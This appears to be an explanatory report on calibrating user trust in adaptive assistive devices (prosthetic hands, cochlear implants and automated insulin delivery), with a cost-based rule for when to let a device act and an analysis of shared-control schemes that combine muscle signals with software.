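# Trust calibration in adaptive assistive devices: evidence from users of prosthetic hands, cochlear implants and automated insulin systems, and its use for AI agents

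## The three devices and what it means to trust them well

An adaptive assistive device takes over part of a bodily function and adjusts its own behaviour without waiting for an instruction each time. Some prosthetic hands finish a grasp that the wearer has begun. Cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of sound by stimulating the auditory nerve, can change their own settings when a room gets noisy. Insulin systems for people with type 1 diabetes adjust the dose every few minutes, day and night. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust in such a device matches its performance. The idea comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other industrial automation. Researchers now also apply it to AI, including AI agents, which do things for a person, such as sending messages or making purchases. People who wear assistive devices have been delegating in this way for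 years, and a device's mistakes can harm them physically.

### What each device does

The wearer of a myoelectric prosthesis, a powered artificial limb, controls it by tensing the remaining arm muscles. Electrodes in the socket pick up the muscles' electrical signals, as *The Reality of Myoelectric Prostheses* explains, and motors open or close the hand. Commercial hands usually have only one or two electrodes, according to *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, so wearers must learn codes, such as tensing two muscles at once, to select different grips. They also get little sense of touch and judge grip force by eye and ear. Experimental hands automate some of this work. The University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own* describes fingertips that sense both pressure and the distance to an object, and a neural network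 that moves each finger into place while the wearer keeps a share of the control. *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (Zaman, Shi and Jiang, 2026) tests a hand that needs no muscle signal. A neural network uses data from a wrist camera and fingertip force sensors to determine when to close the hand, how to shape the fingers and when to let go. The wearer still chooses the object and moves the hand to it.

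A cochlear implant has an external sound processor with microphones and an implanted part that delivers the processed sound as electrical pulses. *Improved Speech Recognition with Automated ForwardFocus* reports that users generally understand speech well in quiet but much worse in background noise, where listening also tires them more than it tires people with normal hearing. Different microphone settings suit different places. Without automation, the user has to recognise the listening situation and decide which program fits, a burden that *A clinical assessment of cochlear implant recipient performance* describes. A scene classifier is software that makes this choice for the user. The one in *Interleaved Acoustic Environments*, a study of 32 implant users, sorts incoming sound into six classes (speech, speech in noise, noise, wind, quiet and music) and selects a program with a matching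 microphone mode. The user can still turn towards the person speaking or move to a quieter table.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin of their own and cannot live without it, but too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system, also called a closed-loop system, combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that adjusts the dose. Most commercial systems are hybrid closed loops, according to the review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*. The algorithm controls basal insulin, the small continuous background supply, while the user enters the carbohydrates in each meal so that the pump can give a bolus, a single larger dose. People often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them. They also have to keep the hardware working, because the algorithm needs sensor data to adjust the dose and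 a failed infusion site stops insulin from entering the body, as *Fully closed-loop systems* points out.

### How their errors differ

When a prosthetic hand fails, the user can see it. Four people with forearm amputations tried the Utah hand, and one of their tasks was to lift a cup and pretend to drink, which required a grip firm enough to hold the cup without breaking it. Marshall Trout, the study's lead author, told Michigan Public (2025) that without shared control, in which user and machine both shape the same action, the participants "crushed it or dropped it every single time".

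Insulin acts slowly by comparison. Most fast-acting formulations begin to work 10 to 15 minutes after delivery and peak between one and two hours, according to *A Hybrid Automata Approach for Monitoring the Patient in the Loop*. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* reports that their action can last up to eight hours. A wrong dose at noon may still be lowering glucose in the evening, and nobody can remove it. The user can only eat sugar to counter a dose that was too large, or add more insulin if it was too small. Because an overdose is the worse mistake, most systems dose rather conservatively.

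Implants pose a different difficulty, because the user hears only sound that the device has already processed. If the classifier picks a setting that suppresses a voice from the side, the user hears a quieter room and may never learn that someone spoke. Some users can check the implant against what they hear in their other ear. *Interleaved Acoustic Environments* plugged and covered that ear in participants with a single implant, because any hearing left in it would have spoiled the test. A user with no such hearing can compare programs or ask a companion what was said.

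| | Prosthetic hand | Cochlear implant with scene classifier | Automated insulin delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does an error show? | At once: the object slips, breaks or stays stuck in the hand | Within a conversation if the user notices a gap; sometimes never | Over one to several hours |
| How bad can it be? | Usually a spill or a breakage; worse with a hot drink or a baby in the hand | Missed speech, effort and fatigue; now and then a missed warning | Severe hypoglycaemia, which can kill; harm from long periods of high glucose |
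| Can the user undo it? | The user can reopen the grip but cannot mend the cup | The user can change the setting in seconds and ask the speaker to repeat | No; the user can only counteract the dose, with sugar or with more insulin |
| Can the user check the device independently? | Yes, by looking, at the price of attention | Hardly, unless the other ear hears | Yes, with a fingerprick blood test, though this checks the glucose reading and not the dose |

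The cochlear implant is the hardest of the three devices to check, though it seldom endangers anyone. The insulin system is by far the most dangerous, but its users can check it with a fingerprick and a separate meter, which measures blood glucose independently of the system's own sensor. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* describes a trial period of several weeks in which new users watch the system closely and some temporarily do more fingerpricks.

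Users also cannot always tell what to blame for a bad result. A high glucose reading at three o'clock may come from the algorithm, a kinked tube, or a lunch entered as 40 grams of carbohydrate that contained 60, and the reading is the same in each case. When a prosthetic hand crushes a cup, the wearer at least knows that something failed, even if they cannot always tell whether the muscle signal or the software caused it.

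### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's expectation that a device will do what they need in a situation where failure would leave them worse off. This is close to the definition Lee and See gave in *Trust in automation* in 2004, which later work on AI has adopted. Reliance is letting the device act rather than acting oneself or correcting it. Lee and See insist on separating trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, because other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

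How much people rely on a system can differ from how much they say they trust it. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had people identify colours with an automated aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the groups. The experiment may have missed a difference in trust, but behaviour clearly changed without a matching change in the ratings. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers kept them from approaching the experts.

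Zaman and colleagues had twelve people use a prosthetic hand in three modes. In the autonomous mode the software both grasped and released; in the hybrid mode it grasped and the user triggered the release with a flap of the elbow; in the manual mode the user triggered both. Participants rated the autonomous mode least reliable, at 2.58 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.17 for the manual mode. But when they chose a mode overall, the autonomous mode got 4.5 of the 12 votes (a person torn between two modes split the vote), as many as the hybrid, and the manual mode got only 3. The autonomous mode left users less to do and, by informal observation, was about twice as fast as the manual mode. Zaman and colleagues suspect that novelty also helped. Neither preferring a mode nor wearing a device is the same as relying on it. *Upper limb activity in myoelectric prosthesis users* tracked 20 people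 with activity monitors and found that longer wear did not necessarily mean more use of the artificial hand relative to the other one.

Calibrated trust is high where the device performs well and low where it performs badly. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the automation's capability, with good calibration on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. They add two properties that matter for these devices, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. A user who trusts a pump that is right 70% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the device as a whole. Users of automated insulin systems often show specificity. Even experienced users have the least confidence in the system around exercise and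 meals, according to *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*.

Overtrust and distrust are states of mind. The corresponding acts are over-reliance, which means letting the device act where the user would do better, and under-reliance, which means refusing its help where it would do better. Showing that either has occurred, or that someone's trust is miscalibrated, requires evidence of the device's performance that is independent of the user's opinion. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* states this requirement for calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes the tendency of studies to measure calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the machine. Such a count is not very informative on its own, because someone who overrides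 a device every time will catch all its errors but also reject all its correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of catching errors must also test whether people leave correct output alone.

### When to let the device act

"Better" needs a definition, and costs supply one. Let D be the loss a user can expect if the device acts, U the loss to expect if the user acts instead, and E the effort of acting oneself, which covers time and attention as well as tired muscles. An expected loss is the chance of each failure multiplied by how much that failure would cost, added up. The user should let the device act when

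D < U + E.

Suppose for simplicity that a failure costs the same amount, K, whoever causes it, and that the device succeeds with probability p and the user with probability q. The rule then reads (1 − p)K < (1 − q)K + E, which rearranges to

p > q − E/K.

So letting the device act can be the right choice even when it is somewhat worse than its user. It can be worse by up to E/K, which grows with the effort saved and shrinks as the stakes rise. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives essentially this condition for people who receive advice from an AI, with K as the reward for a right answer plus the penalty for a wrong one.

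Holstein and colleagues draw a different conclusion from it, however. They count it as over-reliance when a person defers to a less accurate AI to save effort, even if that person is perfectly informed and rational, and they propose paying people a bonus for correct independent work. This makes sense for an employer who wants accuracy and does not bear the effort. It makes much less sense for the wearer of a prosthetic hand, who does bear the effort and uses the device largely to reduce it. For assistive devices, the definitions should therefore include effort. Over-reliance is letting the device act when D is greater than U + E, and under-reliance is refusing it when D is less than U + E.

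In the study by Zaman and colleagues, 77.9% of releases succeeded at the first attempt when the hand's software triggered them, and 95.8% did when the user triggered them with the elbow. The gap is 17.9 percentage points, so under the rule, leaving the release to the software is worthwhile only if E is more than 0.179 times K. This means a failed release must be less than about five and a half times as bad for the user as an elbow flap. Suppose two people wear this hand and know these figures exactly. One has a sore shoulder and is sorting sponge balls, and is right to leave the release to the software. The other is handing a full glass to a guest, and is right to flap the elbow. Both have the same calibrated trust in the software but rely on it differently.

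Unlike with release, the software was about as reliable as the user at grasping. Its grasps succeeded 93.3% of the time in the autonomous mode, compared with 94.9% for grasps the user triggered. That 1.6-point gap is smaller than the noise, since the success rate of the same automatic grasp was 2.2 points lower in the hybrid mode, at 91.1%. On these figures, a sensible user would hand over the grasp much more readily than the release, which is an example of what Lee and See call specificity.

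A device's success rate varies from person to person, as do the stakes and the effort. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* notes that how insulin moves through the body differs substantially between patients. In a pilot study of implant users, *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Obtain Signal Processing Technology Preference*, two participants preferred one noise-reduction setting regardless of the scene. A classifier that switches that setting off in quiet places makes the wrong choice for those two, even if it serves the average listener well.

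The user's own skill also matters. *Human Factors and Data Logging Processes With the Use of Advanced Technology*, a review, describes adults with type 1 diabetes who received a calculator for their bolus doses. Those who were confident in their mathematics did their own sums and became less likely to use the device over time. The rule leads us to expect this, because a high q leaves less for the calculator to add, though the review calls it paradoxical. Doing their own sums is a good decision provided their arithmetic is as good as they think.

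That proviso matters because people can only apply the rule to the probabilities they believe, so a user with a wrong p can follow the rule correctly and still make the wrong choice. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 participants a simulated AI with a fixed accuracy in each of three tasks. Whether participants accepted its output depended mainly on how accurate they believed it to be.

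A bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision either. An insulin pump may give a sensible dose for the glucose it measures, but its user may then have to run for a bus, and their glucose falls too low. Studies of AI advice often define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that standard, the user relied too much on the pump. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue against this use of hindsight. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and ask how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI. Siding with it more often than that is over-reliance, and siding with it less often is under-reliance. They also weigh mistakes by their consequences, since the choice hardly matters when the person and the AI would do about equally well.

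### Who the evidence comes from

Device users have much more at stake than the participants in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, who classified distorted images for at most £1.80. "It's delivering deadly insulin into my son, 24/7," a parent said in *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, a study of a hybrid closed-loop insulin system. A prosthesis user in *Neuromusculoskeletal Arm Prostheses* described his trust in terms of being able to carry a wineglass "with wine in it", which he would never have tried with his earlier electrodes. In *Experience of adults with upper-limb difference and their views on sensory feedback*, people worried about holding babies, and 37.5% of those surveyed reported trouble holding objects without dropping or crushing them.

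Such users also have time to find out what their device can do. Three prosthesis users in *Myoelectric prosthesis users and non-disabled individuals wearing a simulated prosthesis* wore theirs for 10 to 13 hours a day. Franzke, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2019) interviewed 15 users for *Users’ and therapists’ perceptions of myoelectric multi-function upper limb prostheses*, who had an average of 3.15 years' experience with a multi-function hand. One of the nine people in *Perspectives on the comparative benefits of body-powered and myoelectric upper limb prostheses* had owned a prosthesis for 33 years. Experiments on AI advice seldom last longer than an afternoon. Most of the prosthesis users' long experience, though, is with ordinary myoelectric hands. Hands that start a grasp automatically are laboratory devices, which people have used for hours rather than years.

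The samples are small. Four people with amputations tried the Utah hand, and participants in Zaman and colleagues' study preferred automation to manual control by only one and a half votes out of twelve. For *What training and support do people need*, Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 users of an automated insulin system. Interview studies like this one can show what kinds of trouble people have, but not how common each kind is.

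Larger samples can still be skewed by who volunteers. For *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology*, Pinsker, Müller and colleagues (2021), several of whom worked for the pump's maker, e-mailed invitations to insulin-pump users who had at least 21 days of pump data. This excluded people who had given up in the first fortnight. Many people also give up on prosthetic hands. *Designing Prosthetic Hands With Embodied Intelligence* cites rejection rates of 18 to 23% for myoelectric prostheses, with another 30% of users wearing theirs only as a passive device. Surveys of current users will therefore tend to overstate how much everyone who has tried a device trusts it.

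Another weakness of prosthesis research is that many participants have two working hands. They wear the artificial hand on a bracket or beside their own. *Virtual Training of the Myosignal* explains that amputees are few and hard to recruit, and that using able-bodied participants allows larger groups, but it advises caution about the results. In its main study, *One Body, Two Minds* (2026) tested a robotic hand with variable autonomy only on able-bodied participants, which it calls a critical limitation. Fourteen of the fifteen people Zaman and colleagues recruited were also able-bodied.

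Stand-ins without a limb difference may serve quite well for studying movement. In *Myoelectric prosthesis users and non-disabled individuals wearing a simulated prosthesis*, 12 stand-ins compensated for the stiff hand in much the same way as the three real users did. Stand-ins may be less suitable for studying feelings about the device. *Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback* compared 28 people without a limb difference and 10 with one, and frustration varied more within the second group. For the decision rule, a stand-in can help to estimate how often the hand succeeds, but K and E depend on the person who has to live with it. Zaman and colleagues' able-bodied participants cared most about comfort and fatigue, while their one participant with a limb difference, a man of 61, put reliability and predictability first. He was most comfortable with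 manual control, but said he would prefer the autonomous mode for daily life if it became more reliable.

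## How a prosthetic hand divides control between muscle signals and software

In a prosthetic hand, the device and the user often share a single grasp, whereas the decision rule above assigns each action to one or the other. For example, software may turn the wrist towards a mug while the user decides when to close the fingers. How designers divide the grasp determines how much work it takes to correct the software's mistakes, and in some designs the user cannot correct them at all.

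### From muscle signal to motor command

To pinch a small cube between thumb and index finger, a person tenses the forearm muscles that bend the fingers. *Shared-Control Decreases the Physical and Cognitive Demands of Maintaining a Secure Grip* (Trout, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand built at the University of Utah and controlled through a sleeve of 32 electrodes that sampled the muscles 1,000 times a second. The software took the signal at each electrode and the difference between every pair of electrodes, 528 channels in all, and averaged the strength of each channel over 300 milliseconds. Thirty times a second, a decoder turned those averages into one number, from 0 for a fully extended thumb to 1 for a fully flexed one. The decoder was a Kalman filter, a statistical method that revises its estimate with every new measurement, and the researchers had fitted it to recordings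 of five full pinches and five full extensions. Under ordinary muscle control, the motor moves the thumb to the decoded position.

Simpler hands lack most of this. Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use* that in the most basic scheme, one pair of opposing muscles opens and closes the hand. In their version, tensing the muscles that flex the wrist closes the hand, tensing them harder closes it faster, and tensing the muscles that extend the wrist opens it. Some newer commercial systems recognise patterns of muscle activity and match each pattern to a movement. Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses* that these systems still move only one joint at a time, and that tired muscles, sweat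 or a shifted electrode can disrupt them. According to the review *Emerging Frontiers in Robotic Upper-Limb Prostheses*, a decoder that learned its patterns with the arm in one position may also misinterpret signals from the same muscles when the arm is in another, and the hand or wrist then moves when the wearer did not intend it to.

Every hand with a decoder already depends on software to interpret its user's muscle signals. But the decoder has no information about the cube, so the user has to supply all of it by watching the fingers and adjusting the muscles. Shared control begins when sensors on the device supply some of that information instead.

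### What sensors and cameras add

The Utah group fitted the fingertips of a commercial hand with pressure sensors and infrared proximity sensors. They trained a neural network to estimate the distance between the thumb and an object from the sensor readings, using data from 20 approaches by the thumb to each of three white objects: a cylinder, a cube and a cone. Adding the estimated distance to the thumb's current position gives the point where the thumb should meet the object. The estimates were most accurate at close range and tended to be too long while the thumb was moving.

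Cameras work from further away. *HannesImitation* (2025) describes early systems that estimated an object's size and distance, then set the grip type and hand opening to match. A person whose artificial wrist stays still has to swing the elbow, shoulder and hip to bring the hand to the right angle. To avoid this, Vasile, Maiettini and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Wrist Control on the Hannes Prosthesis*, use computer vision to keep turning the wrist towards the object as the arm approaches it.

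In most camera-based prosthetic hands, the camera supplies a candidate grasp and the user tenses a muscle only to confirm or start it, as *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) describes. *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning* (2025) criticizes the need for a particular contraction at each phase of the grasp and removes the muscle signal altogether. Zaman and colleagues then added gestures to a hand of this kind so that the user could again decide when it acts. *Watch, Learn, Assist* (2026) goes furthest towards full automation, with software that controls a whole sequence, such as picking up an object and setting it down, or pouring into a mug. It also notes that most camera-based hands remain semi-autonomous.

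Even with better cameras, a prosthetic hand will still need the user's input, because the right grip depends on what the person means to do next. Someone who wants to drink from a cup may hold it differently from someone who wants to put it upside down in a rack. Mouchoux and colleagues note that systems based on object recognition choose a grip to suit the object, whereas people choose one to suit the manipulation. The software can therefore identify the cup correctly and still prepare the wrong grasp. The outcome then depends on how the hand combines the user's commands with the automatic ones.

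### Taking turns

Mouchoux and colleagues compared three ways of combining muscle signals with software. Their prosthetic hand could open and close, and its wrist could rotate and bend. As the arm approached an object, the software moved the wrist to the correct angle and kept the hand open. The user closed the fingers.

In the sequential scheme, any command from the user stops the automation on every joint until 1.5 seconds after the last command. In the simultaneous scheme, the automation runs only while the user is moving a joint. When the user opens the hand, for example, the software adjusts the wrist. In the continuous scheme, the automation runs on every joint except the one the user is moving, and it resumes control of that joint 1.5 seconds after the user stops.

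Ten able-bodied people aged 24 to 55 wore the hand on their left forearm. On each trial they had to grasp a box or a cylinder from a given side, as fast as possible, and move it to a free spot on the table. The wrist always started 80 degrees from the required angle, so every trial required a correction. During the task, a beep sounded at unpredictable moments and continued until they pressed a button with their right hand. The delay before each press was used to measure mental load.

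To compare the schemes rather than the quality of a particular camera or decoder, the experimenters replaced both with near-perfect substitutes. Push-buttons around the participant's real hand detected which movement the person wanted, and muscle activity set only its speed. A motion-capture system tracked the prosthesis, and the software had the objects' positions in advance. In some blocks, the experimenters added a constant error of 30 or 60 degrees to the automatic wrist position without telling the participants. Each person did 24 trials in each of ten conditions: three schemes at three levels of error, plus a manual condition.

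When the automation made no errors, all three schemes were faster than manual control and needed less muscle input. The simultaneous scheme helped least. It required participants to move something to keep the automation running, and they often sent "open" commands to a hand that was already fully open. None of the schemes made people respond to the beep faster than they did under manual control, so the experiment gave no sign that automation freed attention.

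With a 30-degree error, the simultaneous scheme was slower than manual control, and with a 60-degree error, all three schemes were. The median increase in completion time was 3.1 seconds for the sequential scheme, 6.3 for the simultaneous and 9.1 for the continuous. With the 60-degree error, people also responded to the beep more slowly under the simultaneous and continuous schemes than under manual control, but not under the sequential scheme.

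This happened because the two schemes responded differently to a correction. In the sequential scheme, a user who started to correct the wrist got ordinary manual control of the hand and could finish the grasp. In the simultaneous scheme, if a user corrected the wrist's rotation and then started on its bend, the software turned the rotation back to the wrong angle. Participants sometimes alternated between the two joints until they happened on a position from which they could grasp.

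This affects the decision rule, which assumed that a user who takes over performs the action with the usual effort and expected loss. Only the sequential scheme came close to meeting this assumption. When the automation keeps working against the user's commands, the effort E rises, and U, the expected loss from acting oneself, may rise too. A person might then sensibly accept a mediocre automatic grasp because correcting it is so hard. An observer counting overrides would see few and might mistake this for trust.

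Mouchoux and colleagues favour the sequential scheme for prostheses, and their evidence seems to support this, with some reservations. Their push-buttons registered users' commands almost without error. If commands were decoded from muscle signals instead, a stray contraction would stop a correct automatic movement. This would affect the sequential scheme most, because any command stops all automatic movement. The automation's errors were also constant within a block, whereas a camera is more likely to be right many times and then suddenly wrong. People with amputations could not use the push-button set-up. Mouchoux and colleagues also mention an alternative, an earlier prosthetic controller that checks whether the automatic movement agrees with the user's partial command and gives the user priority if it does not.

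### Software that repeats the user's own grip

In the sequential scheme the software had its own target for the grasp, whereas Thomas and colleagues took the target from the user. Their method, haptic shared control, combines automatic gripping with touch feedback. The wearer first lifts an object by muscle control, while a motor on the upper arm vibrates more strongly as the grip tightens. If the object stays up for a second without slipping or breaking, the software stores the average grip force. The vibration then stops, and a blue light on the prosthesis shows that automatic gripping is available. From then on, the wearer only has to tense the wrist muscles briefly, and the hand closes by itself until its grip force is within 5% of the stored value.

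The wearer can stop an automatic closing by tensing the muscles that open the hand, or turn the automation off with a button. The automation also turns itself off when an object breaks or drops, and stays off until the wearer completes another successful lift without it. A single failure returns control to the wearer if the sensors can detect it, so the wearer does not have to notice a series of failures and turn the automation off.

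Thirty people without amputations used a hook-shaped gripper to lift an object as many times as they could in seven one-minute trials. The object had a hinged wall that collapsed under too much force. Ten people used plain muscle control, ten used muscle control with vibration, and ten used the full shared system.

| | Muscle control only | With vibration | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
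| Attempts | 531 | 522 | 433 |
| Successful three-second lifts | 190 (36%) | 208 (40%) | 257 (59%) |
| Breakages | 81 (15%) | 72 (14%) | 31 (7%) |
| Drops | 8 | 10 | 5 |

In 110 of the shared-system group's attempts, about a quarter of the total, the automation was off and users controlled the hand themselves. Even with these attempts included, the group's chance of a successful lift was significantly higher than that of either other group. Vibration alone helped people keep their grip force within the safe range but did not significantly improve their lifting. Thomas and colleagues suggest that such feedback arrives too late, because it informs users of an error only after they have made it.

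What about mental effort? The participants wore a headset that shines near-infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygenation, a sign of how hard the front of the brain is working. Thomas and colleagues combined this with performance into a score for neural efficiency:

N = (z(lifts) − z(brain activity)) / √2

Each z is how many standard deviations a result lies above or below the average for everyone in the study. A person scores high by lifting more often than others, showing less brain activity, or both. Users of the shared system scored significantly higher than the group with plain muscle control, but not significantly higher than the group with vibration.

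The safer conclusion is that people who shared control achieved more with about the same effort. The study does not prove that sharing control makes the task less tiring. Brain activity by itself did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.086 for the shared system against plain muscle control), and neither did people's ratings of mental effort (p = 0.68). The brain activity results also cover only one of four regions, which the authors chose to discuss because it showed the largest changes. With only ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in effort. Thomas and colleagues also suspect that everyone had to concentrate on placing the gripper under a mark on the object, which the automation did not help with.

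### Blending the two signals

So far the user and the software have controlled a joint one at a time. A blend combines their commands continuously. The simplest version uses fixed shares:

position = b × user + (1 − b) × machine

Here b is the user's share of control, and both signals run from 0 (open hand) to 1 (closed hand). *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) described this linear blending as a de facto standard in shared control, widely used in assistive wheelchairs. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) keeps b constant when combining a driver's joypad input with automatic steering.

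Suppose a hand uses b = 0.6, so that the user has the larger share. The software has mistaken a slim bottle for a wide jar and holds the fingers nearly open, at 0.2. The user notices and tenses the muscles as hard as possible, which gives a user signal of 1. The hand moves to

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the fingers meet the bottle only at 0.8, the user cannot grip it, however hard they try. The reverse error may be worse. If the software holds the hand fully closed, at 1, and the user tries to open it completely, the hand stops at 0.4 and keeps its grip on an object that the fingers touch at 0.3. In general, the user can reach positions from (1 − b) × machine to (1 − b) × machine + b, a span of b. With b = 0.6, two fifths of the hand's range is always out of reach, and the software's estimate determines which part.

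Users can override the software more easily when the blend applies to speeds rather than positions. If the user and the software push at full speed in opposite directions, a user with a 60% share still moves the hand the way they want, at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of full speed. A user with a share below one half could not overcome the software at full speed.

Many systems give the machine a larger share of control as the software becomes more certain of what the user is trying to do. This makes sense when the estimate is right, but *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) observes that users often lose authority over the robot when its prediction is highly confident. Confident errors are therefore the hardest to overrule. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) limits the machine's share to 0.8 so that the person always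 keeps some control, but that doesn't guarantee that the person can overrule the machine. If a hand blended positions with that limit, full effort in the bottle example would bring the fingers only to 0.36.

A better safeguard is to treat strong disagreement as evidence that the software is wrong. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that did this for two people with paralysis of all four limbs, who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes implanted in the brain. The software normally took a larger share of control as it became more certain which grasp the person was aiming for. But when the person's command differed greatly from the software's, the person's share rose so that they could "break away". The researchers also set a minimum share to suit each user's needs and abilities. Because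 brain signals are noisy, a low minimum may help some users but frustrate others.

People value control over a device even when giving some of it up would improve the results. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide a robot arm to objects with a joystick, at several levels of automatic assistance. More assistance improved their performance but reduced their sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions cause what happens. Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries found full automation much less effortful but were, on average, more satisfied with manual control. Jacob George, who directs the Utah laboratory, told NPR, in a report republished by Michigan Public, that people dislike a robotic hand that outperforms them because it feels foreign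 and outside their control. If so, the sense of control that users lose when they hand over a movement can partly offset the effort E in the decision rule, and a designer who measures only speed and success will give the machine too much control.

### The Utah formula

Trout and colleagues used a different sum in 2022:

position = machine + user × (1 − machine)

The software first moves the thumb to the predicted point of contact. The user's signal then controls the remaining range. The table compares this with the fixed blend when the machine's signal is 0.2.

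| User's signal | User alone | Fixed blend, b = 0.6 | Utah formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hand relaxed) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 1 (full effort) | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |

Full effort now closes the hand fully, whatever the software estimates. The formula also makes the thumb move less in response to the muscle signal, especially for small objects, which the thumb meets further along its path. A tremor of 0.1 in the signal moves the thumb by 0.07 if the software expects contact at 0.3, but by only 0.02 if it expects contact at 0.8. This smaller response gives the user finer control over the force.

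Damping alone would not stop objects from falling, however. One participant's thumb touched the test cube at about 0.3, and their muscle signal repeatedly dropped far enough below that level to lose the cube under ordinary control. A fixed blend with the machine at 0.3 would have made each lapse smaller but not prevented it, because the blended signal falls below 0.3 whenever the user's signal does. To prevent lapses with a blend, designers would have to set the machine's target tighter than the point of contact. In the Utah formula, the machine's signal sets a minimum grip, so the user can tighten the grip but cannot loosen it below that minimum by relaxing.

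To let users release an object, Trout and colleagues added a switch. If the decoder registers an attempt to extend the thumb past half of its extension range, the user alone controls the thumb. Flexing by 1% of the range restores shared control. Users can therefore tighten their grip gradually but need a deliberate, fairly strong signal to let go. This is sensible for someone carrying a sturdy glass, since an accidental release would do more harm than an accidental squeeze. But a wearer with tired muscles, or with a decoder that gives weak readings, could find it harder to put something down than to hold it.

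Two further rules limit what the sensors can do. The thumb moves only when the infrared reading passes a threshold, so the software has no effect when no object is near. Once the thumb touches the object, the machine's signal freezes until the user lets go, which stops a later misreading from changing the grip.

Three people with intact hands, all new to myoelectric prostheses, tested the scheme. They had to hold a cube with the prosthesis for two minutes while pressing a button each time a small motor vibrated on their collarbone. With muscle control alone, they dropped the cube a median of three times per trial, and up to eight times. With shared control, there was a single drop, and muscle activity was 49% lower. Participants noticed the vibration about equally often in both conditions but responded faster with shared control, which Trout and colleagues take as a sign of lower mental load.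 They report a 32% reduction in response time, although the averages they give, 0.44 and 0.72 seconds, imply 38%.

Mouchoux and colleagues found no such reduction in attention, possibly because their task was different. Their participants reached for an object and needed the automation for a few seconds. Holding a cube still for two minutes requires constant attention if the grip can fail at any moment, so automation can reduce the attention needed by more. The cube test is limited evidence, with three participants and one object, but its results suggest that the benefit of shared control depends on which part of a task the software takes over.

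### Tests with amputees, and the missing home trial

The same group's larger study, published in December 2025, extended the idea from one thumb to all the fingers, so the hand can fit itself to an irregular object. When the system detects a slight twitch in the muscle that flexes the hand, a sign that the wearer wants to grasp something, the software starts to help. According to Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2025), nine people with intact limbs and four with amputations tried the hand on several types of grip and on everyday tasks, including moving eggs, picking up paper and drinking from a mug.

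Participants controlled the force and position of their grip more precisely with muscle control and automation combined than with either alone. Because the combination outperformed automation alone, the user's signal must have done more than trigger the software. Without assistance, the four amputees failed every time they tried to lift a cup to drink. With it, they succeeded "very reliably", Trout told NPR. They needed little training, according to the University of Utah. Participants also reported that sharing control reduced the mental effort of the tasks without increasing the physical effort.

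A change from constant failure to reliable success is a big effect, even in four people. But both conditions used the same laboratory hand, so the study tested the assistance and did not compare the hand with the devices people already own. One participant, Samoana Matagi, wore a body-powered hook on the other arm. An experienced user of such a hook can feel the cable pull and may already handle a plastic cup quite well. For that user, U in the decision rule is the result with the hook, which the study did not measure.

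Laboratory tests also leave out much of what would teach a user when to rely on the hand. The tasks were known in advance, and someone was there if an egg broke. At home, the wearer would encounter wet glasses, black gloves and crowded shelves, and the hand's infrared sensors might sometimes respond to the wrong object. The wearer would also use the hand when tired or distracted, and after the electrodes had shifted during the day. Nature Asia also lists long-term use across a wide range of people as a subject for further research.

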